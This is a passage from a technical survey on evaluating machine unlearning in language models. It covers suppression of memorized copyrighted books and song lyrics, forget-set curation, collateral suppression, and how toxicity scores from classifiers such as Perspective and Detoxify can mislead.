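|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 |
| Instruction not to violate copyright | 54.1 | 33.4 |
| MemFree filter | 24.8 | 36.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 64.1 | 16.9 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2 | 28.3 |

The win rate is the probability that a method does better than another, randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen passage and similarity measure. It ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much text the model still reproduces. The two unlearning methods with the highest win rates also lowered the factual score by 30 to 58 per cent, although a copyright request should leave facts intact. A plain instruction came fairly close to them and removed less knowledge, but it failed on some articles.

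The measure of similarity in meaning is harder to interpret than the other seven. A model that retains the facts reported in an article will tend to produce text with a similar meaning, which may be permissible. A lower score could therefore reflect less copying or a loss of factual knowledge.

### Plots, characters and translations

A story can also copy a novel without repeating any of its sentences. American courts have long treated this as possible infringement. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the court explained that copyright cannot be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested for such copying with 118 novels. It gave a model the beginning of a story based on an event in one of the novels, asked it to write an original story, and checked the result for about 20 major events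 from the novel and the names of its characters. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the events, or more than three characters whom the prompt had not named.

Llama 3 8B copied characters in 4.5 per cent of stories, and the 70B version did so in 15.6 per cent. Their rates of literal copying, measured separately on passages from 16 books, were 0.2 and 10.5 per cent. A test of literal copying alone would have detected almost no copying by the smaller model. The MemFree filter reduced literal copying but not the copying of events and characters. The automatic check for copied characters closely matched human readers' judgements, but the check for copied events was less accurate.

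Ahmed and colleagues also found similarities to the original work in text that their score ignored. GPT-4.1's near-verbatim recall for *A Game of Thrones* was exactly zero, but the model had written a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others in the snow, with the novel's characters and much of its plot.

Unlearning may affect plots and characters more than a filter does. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuned models in English and Dutch before and after NPO. Exact matches on the forget set fell from nearly 100 per cent to zero, and ROUGE fell from almost 1 to between 0.15 and 0.20. Scores for similarity in world-building also dropped sharply, though less in Dutch than in English. This is encouraging for authors who do not want their characters copied, but a model that has forgotten the plot cannot discuss it either.

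Copyright covers translations, but a faithful French translation of an English novel would score close to zero on any measure of shared words. The available evidence comes from questions and answers, not from books. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) replaces word overlap with a model that judges whether two answers state the same fact, whatever the wording or language. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearning across 174 combinations of language and script. Fewer than 20 per cent of the alternative ways of reaching an answer were blocked as completely as the one used for unlearning. Even unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters had only a weak effect on the same questions in Hindi script. It seems to be an open question whether a model that has stopped reciting a novel in English would still recite it in translation. A developer could easily test this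 by asking the model to recite the novel in another language.

### Why no score settles infringement

A high similarity score does not prove infringement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 per cent of *Frankenstein*, but the book is in the public domain, so this infringes no copyright. Even for protected works, American law permits some copying as fair use, for instance in a parody. Copying can also be a problem when the score is low, as with the borrowed plots and characters. Percentages also depend on the length of the work. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 per cent of Harry Potter, or 3,200 words. Wei and colleagues therefore treat their eight measures as signs of risk and leave infringement to be decided by legal analysis of each case.

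How someone obtained the text may matter as much as the text itself. Cooper and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue in a 2025 study that the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce the protected work. If a user had to try hundreds or thousands of prompts, they think the user should bear some of the responsibility. The same recited chapter could therefore count less against a developer who had made it harder to obtain. A similarity score would be more useful to a court if the tester also reported the prompts, the number of attempts and any safeguards bypassed.

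## Which text has to be forgotten to suppress a book or a song?

A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting her song can supply the lyrics, but an unlearning method trains on particular passages, and somebody has to choose them. The official lyrics are one option, but the model may also have learned the same lines from fan sites, reviews and quotations, and some of the lines may be older than the song. Jha and colleagues call the choice of passages forget set curation. To test different ways of choosing, they built CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from the free library Project Gutenberg.

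### How a work spreads through training data

Jha and colleagues searched large text collections for word-for-word matches with each work. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" on lyrics sites, but also in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a food critic's sandwich review that included the chorus, and a programming forum where someone had used them as filler text.

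Coverage measures how far a work's text has spread through a training collection. It is the share of the work's words that lie in a matching run of at least n words. In a collection used in the later training of the Olmo 3 models, "Never Gonna Give You Up" had a coverage of 94.2 per cent for runs of at least five words and 56.4 per cent for runs of at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Five ordinary words can match by coincidence, so the figure for 25 words is better evidence of copying.

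New songs can spread quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in runs of at least 50 words. Some of these runs appeared more than 10,000 times.

A new work can also contain text that was in the training data before the work was released. About 20 per cent of "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, consists of runs of at least seven words that also appear in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who unlearned every matching passage would make the model worse at quoting the poem.

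Exact matching understates how widely a text has spread, since a change in spacing or capital letters can break a match, and paraphrases and translations don't match at all. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found more near copies than exact ones for about 10 per cent of the repeated sequences examined in a large dataset, and its search was too limited to find all the near copies.

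A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the line from that document, and models can complete passages that were never in their training data. Two of the models that Jha and colleagues examined were trained before "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, came out, but both gave a high probability to parts of its chorus. The chorus is so repetitive that the opening in the prompt already contains most of the continuation.

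### How CleanSlate tests a forget set

The test has five steps:

1. Divide every work into overlapping passages, each with an opening of 100 characters and a continuation of 100 characters. Count a passage as extractable if the model gives the true continuation a probability of at least 0.001.
2. For each model, draw 50 works in which at least 5 per cent of the passages are extractable. These are the request.
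3. Build a forget set for the request.
4. Apply an unlearning method to the model, with Wikipedia text as the retain set.
5. Count the extractable passages again, both in the requested works and in all the others.

A continuation of 100 characters is about 25 tokens, half the length that Cooper and colleagues used for books. It reaches the threshold with an average probability of about 0.76 per token, compared with 0.87 for 50 tokens, so more of the passages that reach it may be predictable text that the model hasn't memorized.

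Jha and colleagues built forget sets in four ways. Two used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One of these searched a sample of the Olmo 3 pretraining data, and the other searched the data from later training. The third was to find the longest exact matches in that later data. Each of these three searches supplied at most 128 passages per work. The fourth forget set contained all the test passages from the requested works.

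Jha and colleagues call the last option a stress test because it uses the same passages for unlearning and testing. It is also fairly realistic for copyright, since a rights holder can normally supply the full text.

They also asked factual questions about the works, drawn from a set of 12,088. One of their example questions is how the caller in Dr. Hook's "Sylvia's Mother" addresses the mother (as "Mrs. Avery"). Six further tests covered general abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and programming. A perfect method would remove all the extractable passages in the requested works and change nothing else.

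### What happened to the requested works and the others

These are the average results for six models with SimNPO. The first two columns give the percentage reduction in extractable passages, and the last two give changes in percentage points.

| Forget set | Requested works | Other works | Factual questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 21.4 | 23.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
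| BM25, later training data | 20.5 | 26.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later training data | 21.6 | 26.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Test passages | 99.4 | 86.3 | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With the searched forget sets, the models on average lost slightly more of the other works than of the works they were meant to forget, but the results varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B and Olmo 3 32B lost 39 to 48 per cent of the extractable passages in the requested works, while Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B lost less than 3 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 29 per cent of the extractable passages in the requested works, but more than half of those in other works. Only Olmo 3 32B lost clearly more of the requested works with every searched set (43 to 45 per cent, against 31 to 36 per cent for other works). For Gemma 3 12B, the two reductions were within three percentage points of each other.

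The searches covered training data for the Olmo models, while the other four models come from developers with their own collections. This difference may not explain why those four hardly changed, because Olmo 3 7B hardly changed either, even though the searches covered part of its own training data.

Using the test passages solved the problem of weak suppression, but it also damaged the models' recall of other works and their general abilities. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost every extractable passage in the works outside the request, and its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by 37.6 points. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the factual questions fell by 21.9 points, from about 35 per cent. Olmo 3 7B kept most of its general ability but still lost 72 per cent of the passages in other works.

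The unlearning method mattered as much as the forget set. Jha and colleagues tested SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU with the same forget sets on three of the models. Each cell below shows the percentage reduction for the requested works, then for other works.

| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| BM25, later training data | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
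| Exact matches, later training data | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Test passages | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

In an earlier abstract, Jha and colleagues reported that searched forget sets often lead to weak suppression. The first row shows that the strength of suppression depends on the method: the same forget set produced reductions of 10.5, 98.2 and 32.8 per cent.

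These numbers don't show that UNDIAL is the best method, because the methods were run with different settings. SimNPO made one pass over the forget set, with the forget loss weighted at an eighth of the retain loss. UNDIAL and RMU made two passes, with the two losses weighted equally. A stronger setting might have made SimNPO suppress more, though equal weights would not have guaranteed a fair comparison, because the losses have different scales.

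Under RMU, Llama lost 97 per cent of the requested passages and nearly 39 points of average general ability, which is close to destroying the model. The other two models barely changed, so RMU's average of 32.8 per cent is not typical of any of the three.

UNDIAL with the test passages gave the most attractive result. It removed every extractable passage in the requested works, left average general ability almost unchanged (+0.1 points) and lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 2.6 points. The songwriter would probably be satisfied, but the model also lost 84 per cent of the extractable passages in other works. This is collateral suppression, the loss of outputs that nobody asked the model to stop producing.

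How much this matters depends on whether the other works are under copyright. A developer may be glad if a model stops reciting thousands of other copyrighted songs. The loss is harder to defend for public-domain books, which make up most of CleanSlate's book collection, because someone may want a model to quote Poe accurately. With SimNPO and the test passages, the models lost about 67 per cent of the extractable passages in books outside the request, compared with 99.5 per cent for songs.

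### Why was nothing selective?

Jha and colleagues suspect that the works depend on shared text. Songs reuse idioms, rhymes and stock phrases, so making one chorus less probable may weaken others. Searched forget sets add to the problem because they include the text around a matching line, such as the sandwich review. The losses were larger for songs than for books, which fits this explanation.

Another possible explanation is the retain set, which consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages. Training directly penalized damage to encyclopedia prose but not to other lyrics. A method could therefore lower its loss by making the model worse at continuing song lyrics in general.

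*Hubble* (2025) trained a set of models for research on memorization, inserting passages from little-known Project Gutenberg books into the training data a known number of times, which allows a cleaner test. It then tried to make a model with eight billion parameters forget half of the passages inserted 256 times and keep the other half. RMU and two other methods damaged the model's memory of the passages it should have kept.

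This happened even though the researchers had removed overlaps between the inserted passages and the rest of the training data, so scattered copies cannot be the whole explanation. When they replaced Wikipedia text in the retain set with the passages to be kept, the general pattern stayed the same and two of the three methods performed worse. Current methods therefore seem to suppress a kind of text more readily than a particular text, even when the forget set is complete.

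CleanSlate leaves open how much of the difference between forget sets comes from their size. For Olmo 3 32B, the set of test passages had 67,323 examples, about 25 times as many as the BM25 search of pretraining data found. Since the number of passes was fixed, the larger set also meant about 25 times as much training. But size can't explain all of the difference, because for Llama the set of test passages was only a third larger than the BM25 set from later training data, yet it raised suppression from 16.7 to 100 per cent. A comparison with equal numbers of examples would show how much the choice of text matters.

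The scores also cover only one kind of recitation. After unlearning with the test passages, a model might still produce the lyrics with small changes, or in response to a longer opening. A forget set of paraphrases might also perform differently, but Jha and colleagues did not test one. On two of the models, doubling the request to 100 works led to similar collateral suppression.

### When the forget set and the retain set overlap

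If the forget set and the retain set contain the same information, the forget loss pushes the model to lose what the retain loss pushes it to keep. MUSE has this problem. The fan encyclopedia in its retain set covers the same story as the novels in its forget set, and MUSE divides its news articles at random, so two reports of one event can end up in different sets.

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap by using a language model to turn each text into simple facts that relate two things, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School". Of 24,763 facts from the news articles to be forgotten, 31.7 per cent also appeared in the articles to be retained. For the novels, the overlap was 33.7 per cent of 41,123 facts. These are rough estimates, because only 76 per cent of the news facts and 61 per cent of the book facts were accurate when the researchers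 checked a sample by hand, and the comparison missed shared facts that the model had worded differently.

Overlap can make a method look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues generated 126,224 questions about the news articles and used them to test a model that had unlearned the articles with NPO and a penalty for changed predictions. The model gave the complete expected answer to 13,315 questions, or 10.5 per cent. After they removed the questions about shared facts, it did so for 3,780 out of 69,609, or 5.4 per cent. About half of the apparent leak rate came from counting facts that the model was meant to keep.

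MUSE's own questions are more affected. Those about the novels involve 2,922 of the extracted facts, 84 per cent of which are also in the encyclopedia. A model could forget the novels completely and still answer many of the questions with facts from the encyclopedia, which would raise its score for knowledge of the novels.

Other tests have the opposite weakness. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLUR* that benchmarks often use forget and retain questions that are too different, which makes unlearning look easy. They combined a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, from Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. When given such pairs, unlearned models gave much less information about the retained book than when asked about it alone. A reader who asks for a comparison of the two series might therefore get a poor answer about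 both.

### How much of the book is needed?

A developer may not need to unlearn the whole text. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tried unlearning with a small random part of each forget set. The table gives their results for the Harry Potter novels, on MUSE's scale from 0 to 100. The rows for 5 per cent are averages over five random selections.

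| Model | Share of forget set used | Reciting the novels | Knowing the novels | Knowing the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained reference | – | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| RMU | 100% | 5.4 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| RMU | 5% | 4.0 | 19.4 | 54.6 |
| NPO | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| NPO | 5% | 0.0 | 3.5 | 36.2 |

Unlearning only 5% of the forget set suppressed recitation about as well as unlearning all of it, and did less damage to knowledge of the encyclopedia. It did not always save computing time, since RMU needed 20 passes over the small set instead of one over the full set, which is the same amount of training.

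The results for the news articles were less clear. With a tenth of the articles, the recitation score was 30.0 for RMU and 20.5 for NPO, compared with 21.0 and 0.0 for the full set. If the aim is to match the retrained reference, which scored 20.8, NPO did better with the tenth than with the full set. Pal and colleagues suggest that small subsets work because the examples in a forget set resemble one another, and expect the effect to shrink if they don't. This could explain why the news results were less clear, since seven novels about the same characters probably have more in common than a random selection of news stories.

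The finding is encouraging for a developer with an incomplete copy of a book, but it is also worryingly consistent with the collateral suppression in CleanSlate. If training on 5 per cent of the Harry Potter text stops a model from reciting the other 95 per cent, the method is affecting passages outside its forget set. In MUSE this counts as success, because those passages come from the same novels. MUSE does not test recitation of any other memorized novel, so it would not show whether the effect had spread to other books.

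Pal and colleagues traced part of the effect to keywords. On the weapons-knowledge benchmark WMDP, they had another model pick out the biological and medical terms in the forget set, then unlearned only those terms. This achieved most of the effect of unlearning the full text. They did not repeat the experiment on the novels. Unlearning names such as "Hogwarts" might similarly suppress knowledge of the novels, but it seems less likely to suppress recall of whole sentences.

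Unlearning with a small forget set may also be less durable. When the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned WMDP models on unrelated mathematics problems, the forgotten biology knowledge sometimes came back faster and more fully in models that had unlearned a small subset.

A forget set may not need the author's words. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write textbook chapters about Harry Potter for readers from primary school to doctoral level, and used 20,000 sentences from them as the forget set. They compared this set with excerpts from the novels by testing models on four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, where guessing gives 25 per cent. With RMU on Llama 3 8B, the excerpts reduced accuracy from 75.6 to 36.8 per cent, but they also reduced the model's score on mathematics problems from 75.3 to 20.6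 per cent. The textbook sentences reduced accuracy to 26.2 per cent and left the mathematics score at 73.3 per cent.

The textbook set also did better in most of the other combinations of model and method. However, Zhu and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge of the story and did not measure recitation. A forget set full of facts about the plot could easily be the wrong choice for a publisher who wants the model to lose the book's sentences but keep the facts.

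## How is a drop in toxicity measured, and how far can the score be trusted?

Insults can take countless forms, so testers can't search a model's output for a fixed text, as they could for copyrighted lyrics. A model that produces no insults in ten answers may also produce one in the eleventh, so testers have to estimate how often toxic text appears. They give the model many prompts, sample several continuations of each, and run every continuation through a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive or hateful. The result depends on the prompts, the sample size and the classifier as well as on the model being tested.

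### Twenty-five continuations per prompt

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, set out the procedure that many later studies follow. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, a quarter of them from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut every sentence in half. The first half serves as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts count as toxic because they score at least 0.5 themselves. The test then has four steps:

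1. Let the model write 25 continuations of a prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.
2. Score each continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary.
3. Keep the highest of the 25 scores and average these maxima over all prompts. This is the expected maximum toxicity.
4. Count the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. This is the toxicity probability.

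On the non-toxic prompts, the smallest version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On the toxic ones, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. It would be easy to read 0.48 as meaning that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic, but the true share is probably far lower. As with repeated questions about a phone number, the probability of at least one hit in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 2 per cent of continuations are toxic, the result depends heavily on k:

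| Continuations per prompt | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 100 | 87% |

GPT-2's score of 0.48 means that about 2.6 per cent of its continuations are toxic if all prompts are equally risky, and more if they are not. Suppose that 4 per cent of prompts lead to toxic text half of the time and the others never do. Then 2 per cent of all continuations are toxic, but only 4 per cent of prompts are affected, compared with 40 per cent if the same risk were spread evenly across prompts. A tester should therefore also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier counts as toxic. On average, this fraction stays the same however many continuations the tester samples.

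Expected maximum toxicity rises with the number of texts sampled, so scores from different sample sizes cannot be compared. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its score was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, samples only five continuations per prompt, so its worst-case scores should be lower than Gehman and colleagues' for the same model.

Even Gehman and colleagues mix sample sizes in one table, which compares ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. On non-toxic prompts, the lowest toxicity probability is 0.17, for PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal states as it generates text. Further training on non-toxic text, a simpler method, scored 0.23. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, so the researchers sampled only 10 per prompt instead of 25. With 25, its score would have been between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how evenly the risk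 is spread over the prompts, so further training may well have been better.

### Prompts about minority groups

ToxiGen is a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without containing a slur. People also use the name for a classifier trained on the dataset and for tests in which a model continues the statements. *UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) uses the dataset as a source of prompts and scores the continuations with Detoxify, a classifier that anyone can download. The paper's scores would not be comparable with a "ToxiGen score" from a study that used the ToxiGen classifier, even if the prompts were the same.

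A toxicity score can depend on the choice of prompts, because a model may respond differently to a swear word and to a calm sentence that belittles disabled people. RealToxicityPrompts covers the first case better and ToxiGen the second. In both, the model continues somebody else's text, which is not much like a conversation with a chatbot.

### What the classifiers measure

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or examine Perspective and found problems with nearly every part of this definition. It is uncertain whether toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment they cite, removing such comments from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The people who labelled Perspective's training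 data also followed a looser rule. They could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might make someone leave, whereas the definition requires both.

A score of 0.9 is also hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did so on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the text is toxic. If only 2 per cent of a model's continuations are toxic, and the continuations otherwise resemble Jigsaw's texts, the odds fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to one, which is a probability of about 16 per cent. An average score of 0.2 therefore does not mean that a fifth of the output is toxic.

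False alarms matter more than usual in this test because it keeps the highest of 25 scores. If unlearning succeeded completely but the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless continuations, the toxicity probability would still be 22 per cent (1 − 0.99^25). A tester who doesn't know the false alarm rate can't tell how much of a remaining score comes from toxic output.

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own ratings. They agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of 100 web documents but only 80 per cent of 100 texts written by GPT-2, and the correlation between ratings and scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples were small and the raters were three of the researchers, but the result suggests that Perspective is less reliable on the model-written text it is used to score in these tests, as might be expected of a classifier trained on reader comments.

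Researchers can keep a copy of Detoxify and run the same version years later, but it is not an independent check on Perspective, because its developers trained it on data from three competitions that Jigsaw organized. The developers warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Several unlearning studies rely on Detoxify. In *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, for example, Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026) score toxicity with Toxic-BERT, one of the Detoxify models.

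Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, so the tester decides what counts as toxic. This at least makes the definition explicit. But two studies that use the same classifier with different policies measure different things, and researchers rarely track policy versions.

### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In February 2023, more than two years after RealToxicityPrompts was published, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran its unchanged sentences through Perspective again (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent (the paper's text gives 49). Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored above 0.75 on the scale of 0 to 1,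 only about 5,200 still did.

They then rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM. Ranked by toxic fraction, 24 models changed place, including one OpenAI model that moved from 35th to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Someone comparing an old score for the original model with a new score for the unlearned one could mistake a change of this size for successful unlearning.

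A subtler mistake is to rescore the continuations but keep the old labels for the prompts. Many prompts in the "toxic" group would no longer qualify, so the model is tested on milder prompts and looks less toxic than it would with up-to-date labels. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend scoring all texts in a comparison at the same time, publishing the texts and recording the date.

The drift will soon end, because Jigsaw is closing the service. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and new requests for access were accepted only until February. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. But from January 2027, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat an unlearning experiment and score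 the new outputs with Perspective, which most of the earlier studies used.

### False alarms and missed hate

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found too many false alarms on other text by or about LGBTQ people, on slurs that a group has reclaimed, and on African-American English. Classifiers have also labelled replies that argue against hate as hateful. Gehman and colleagues attribute such errors partly to classifiers relying on individual words.

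The same reliance makes a classifier miss hate that contains no offensive word. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which readers need some background knowledge to recognize. Performance also varies between languages. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

Both kinds of error can make unlearning look better than it is. If a model stops mentioning gay people, its score falls because there are fewer false alarms, but gay users are unlikely to see this as an improvement. The score also falls if a model replaces slurs with insinuations, because the classifier no longer detects the hate. This second problem is especially likely with ToxiGen prompts, which invite the implicit hate that word-based classifiers tend to miss.

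People also disagree about what is toxic, and their background and beliefs affect how they label borderline cases. Jigsaw did not document who labelled Perspective's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the false alarms on African-American English come from the choice of annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer a score that reflects how many people find a text toxic, so that contested cases remain visible. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

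Perspective can also miss toxic text in long outputs, because it scores only the first 501 characters it receives. A continuation of 20 tokens fits within that limit, but an insult at the end of a long chatbot answer would not be scored.

### When the score falls for the wrong reason

A model can get a low toxicity score by writing nonsense. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) came across this in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. They trained one small add-on module on ordinary instructions and another on toxic ones, then subtracted the second from the first to remove unwanted behaviour from the model's parameters. When they subtracted too much, the text degenerated. In a related experiment on truthfulness, one model wrote that the hare "is known for its ability to move quickly and quickly."

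Hu and colleagues therefore measured how often four-word sequences recurred within an answer, and excluded any model with an average repetition score of 20 or more. They also proposed subtracting only the part of the toxic module that differs from the ordinary one. Among the models that passed, this method lowered the number of toxic answers to 200 test instructions from 25 to 12, or from 12.5 to 6 per cent. They counted an answer as toxic only if Detoxify scored it above 0.8, so these percentages are not comparable with results at the usual threshold of 0.5. They caution that toxicity classifiers are unreliable on abnormal text.

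Perplexity is the most common check on fluency. It is calculated from the probability p that a model gives to each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 18 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Testers can have another model compute the perplexity of the unlearned model's output, which exposes gibberish. They can also measure the unlearned model's own perplexity on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, which exposes general damage but misses breakdowns that occur only on provocative prompts.

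*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) also reports perplexity on toxic continuations. It rose from about 18 to 71 with the paper's own method and to about 2,080 with RMU, which produced mostly unintelligible text on toxic prompts. Some increase is desirable because it means the model assigns toxic text a lower probability. Perplexity alone can't distinguish this improvement from damage to the model, so somebody has to read the output.

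Each check misses something:

| What the model writes | Check that should reveal it | Check that may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Perplexity of the output | Repetition score |
| One phrase again and again | Repetition score | Perplexity of the output, since repeated text is easy to predict |
| Much the same harmless sentence for every prompt | Diversity across continuations | Repetition within a single answer |
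| Something off the subject, or a refusal | Questions about the same groups that deserve a proper answer | All of the above |

The last failure seems the hardest to detect, because a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Muslims could still write fluent, varied text and do well on general knowledge tests.

### UniDetox on ToxiGen prompts

UniDetox makes several models less toxic by fine-tuning them all on the same small set of texts. Lu and colleagues first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on hate speech. They then generated 640 texts by favouring words to which the original model gave a higher probability than the toxic copy did. To test the models, they sampled 25 continuations of each of 940 ToxiGen statements. The table gives the toxicity probability for statements about women, LGBTQ people, and ethnic and religious groups, all of which the hate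 speech had also targeted. Diversity is the number of different word pairs in the continuations relative to their length. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Detoxify | Perspective | Diversity | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
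| with UniDetox | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 10.6 | 30.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 10.7 | 39.3 |
| with UniDetox | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 8.6 | 41.7 |
| with UniDetox | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 7.7 | 36.3 |

Both classifiers measured a large drop in toxicity in all three models. The drop extended to statements about people with disabilities, whom the hate speech data did not cover. On these statements, Llama-2's toxicity probability, as measured by Detoxify, fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

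The classifiers give less consistent results for other methods. On Llama-2, LM-Steer lowered the toxicity probability by about a fifth according to Detoxify (from 0.58 to 0.47), but by more than half according to Perspective (from 0.42 to 0.19). It ranked behind a rival method, DExperts, on Detoxify but ahead of it on Perspective. Since two classifiers with closely related training data can give such different results, a result from only one of them should count as provisional.

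A more serious doubt is that the 25 continuations had become much more alike, as the diversity column shows. This lowers the toxicity probability even if each continuation is as likely to be toxic as before. If each has a 2 per cent chance of being toxic and only ten of the 25 are different, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation falls from 40 to 18 per cent. Lu and colleagues do not report the toxic fraction, which would separate this effect from a real drop in toxicity. Perplexity does not reveal the problem here, since it fell, as one would expect of stock phrases.

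The examples printed in the UniDetox paper also suggest a loss of variety. Given a prompt about the assumption that everyone is either straight or gay, the detoxified GPT-2 XL and OPT models produced exactly the same sentence, "That is the sentiment behind a new study released Wednesday". It is polite and fluent, but it reads like the news reports among the fine-tuning texts. A gentler version of UniDetox kept about nine-tenths of Llama-2's diversity but lowered its toxicity probability, as measured by Detoxify, only from 0.58 to 0.55. For Llama-2 at least, nearly all of the reduction in toxicity came with a loss of variety.

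### REPO and the return of toxicity

Like personal data, toxicity can return after a little further training. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues blame methods that only make toxic output less likely and leave the underlying information in the model. Their own method, representation erasure-based preference optimization (REPO), acts on the model's internal representations instead. It uses 24,576 prompts, each with one harmless and one toxic continuation. A small second network learns to classify each token's representation as belonging to one or the other, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. The language model minimizes

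α × retain loss − (1 − α) × classification loss

where the classification loss is the second network's error and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions on the harmless continuations close to the original ones. If the representations of both continuations match just before the final layer, the model's predictions for the next token must match too.

Here DPO trains the model to prefer the harmless continuation to the toxic one. The toxicity scores are average Perspective scores on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model on ten of the toxic examples.

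| Model | Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (0.513 before unlearning) | REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| | DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| | NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 |
| Gemma 2B (0.486 before unlearning) | REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| | DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| | NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 |

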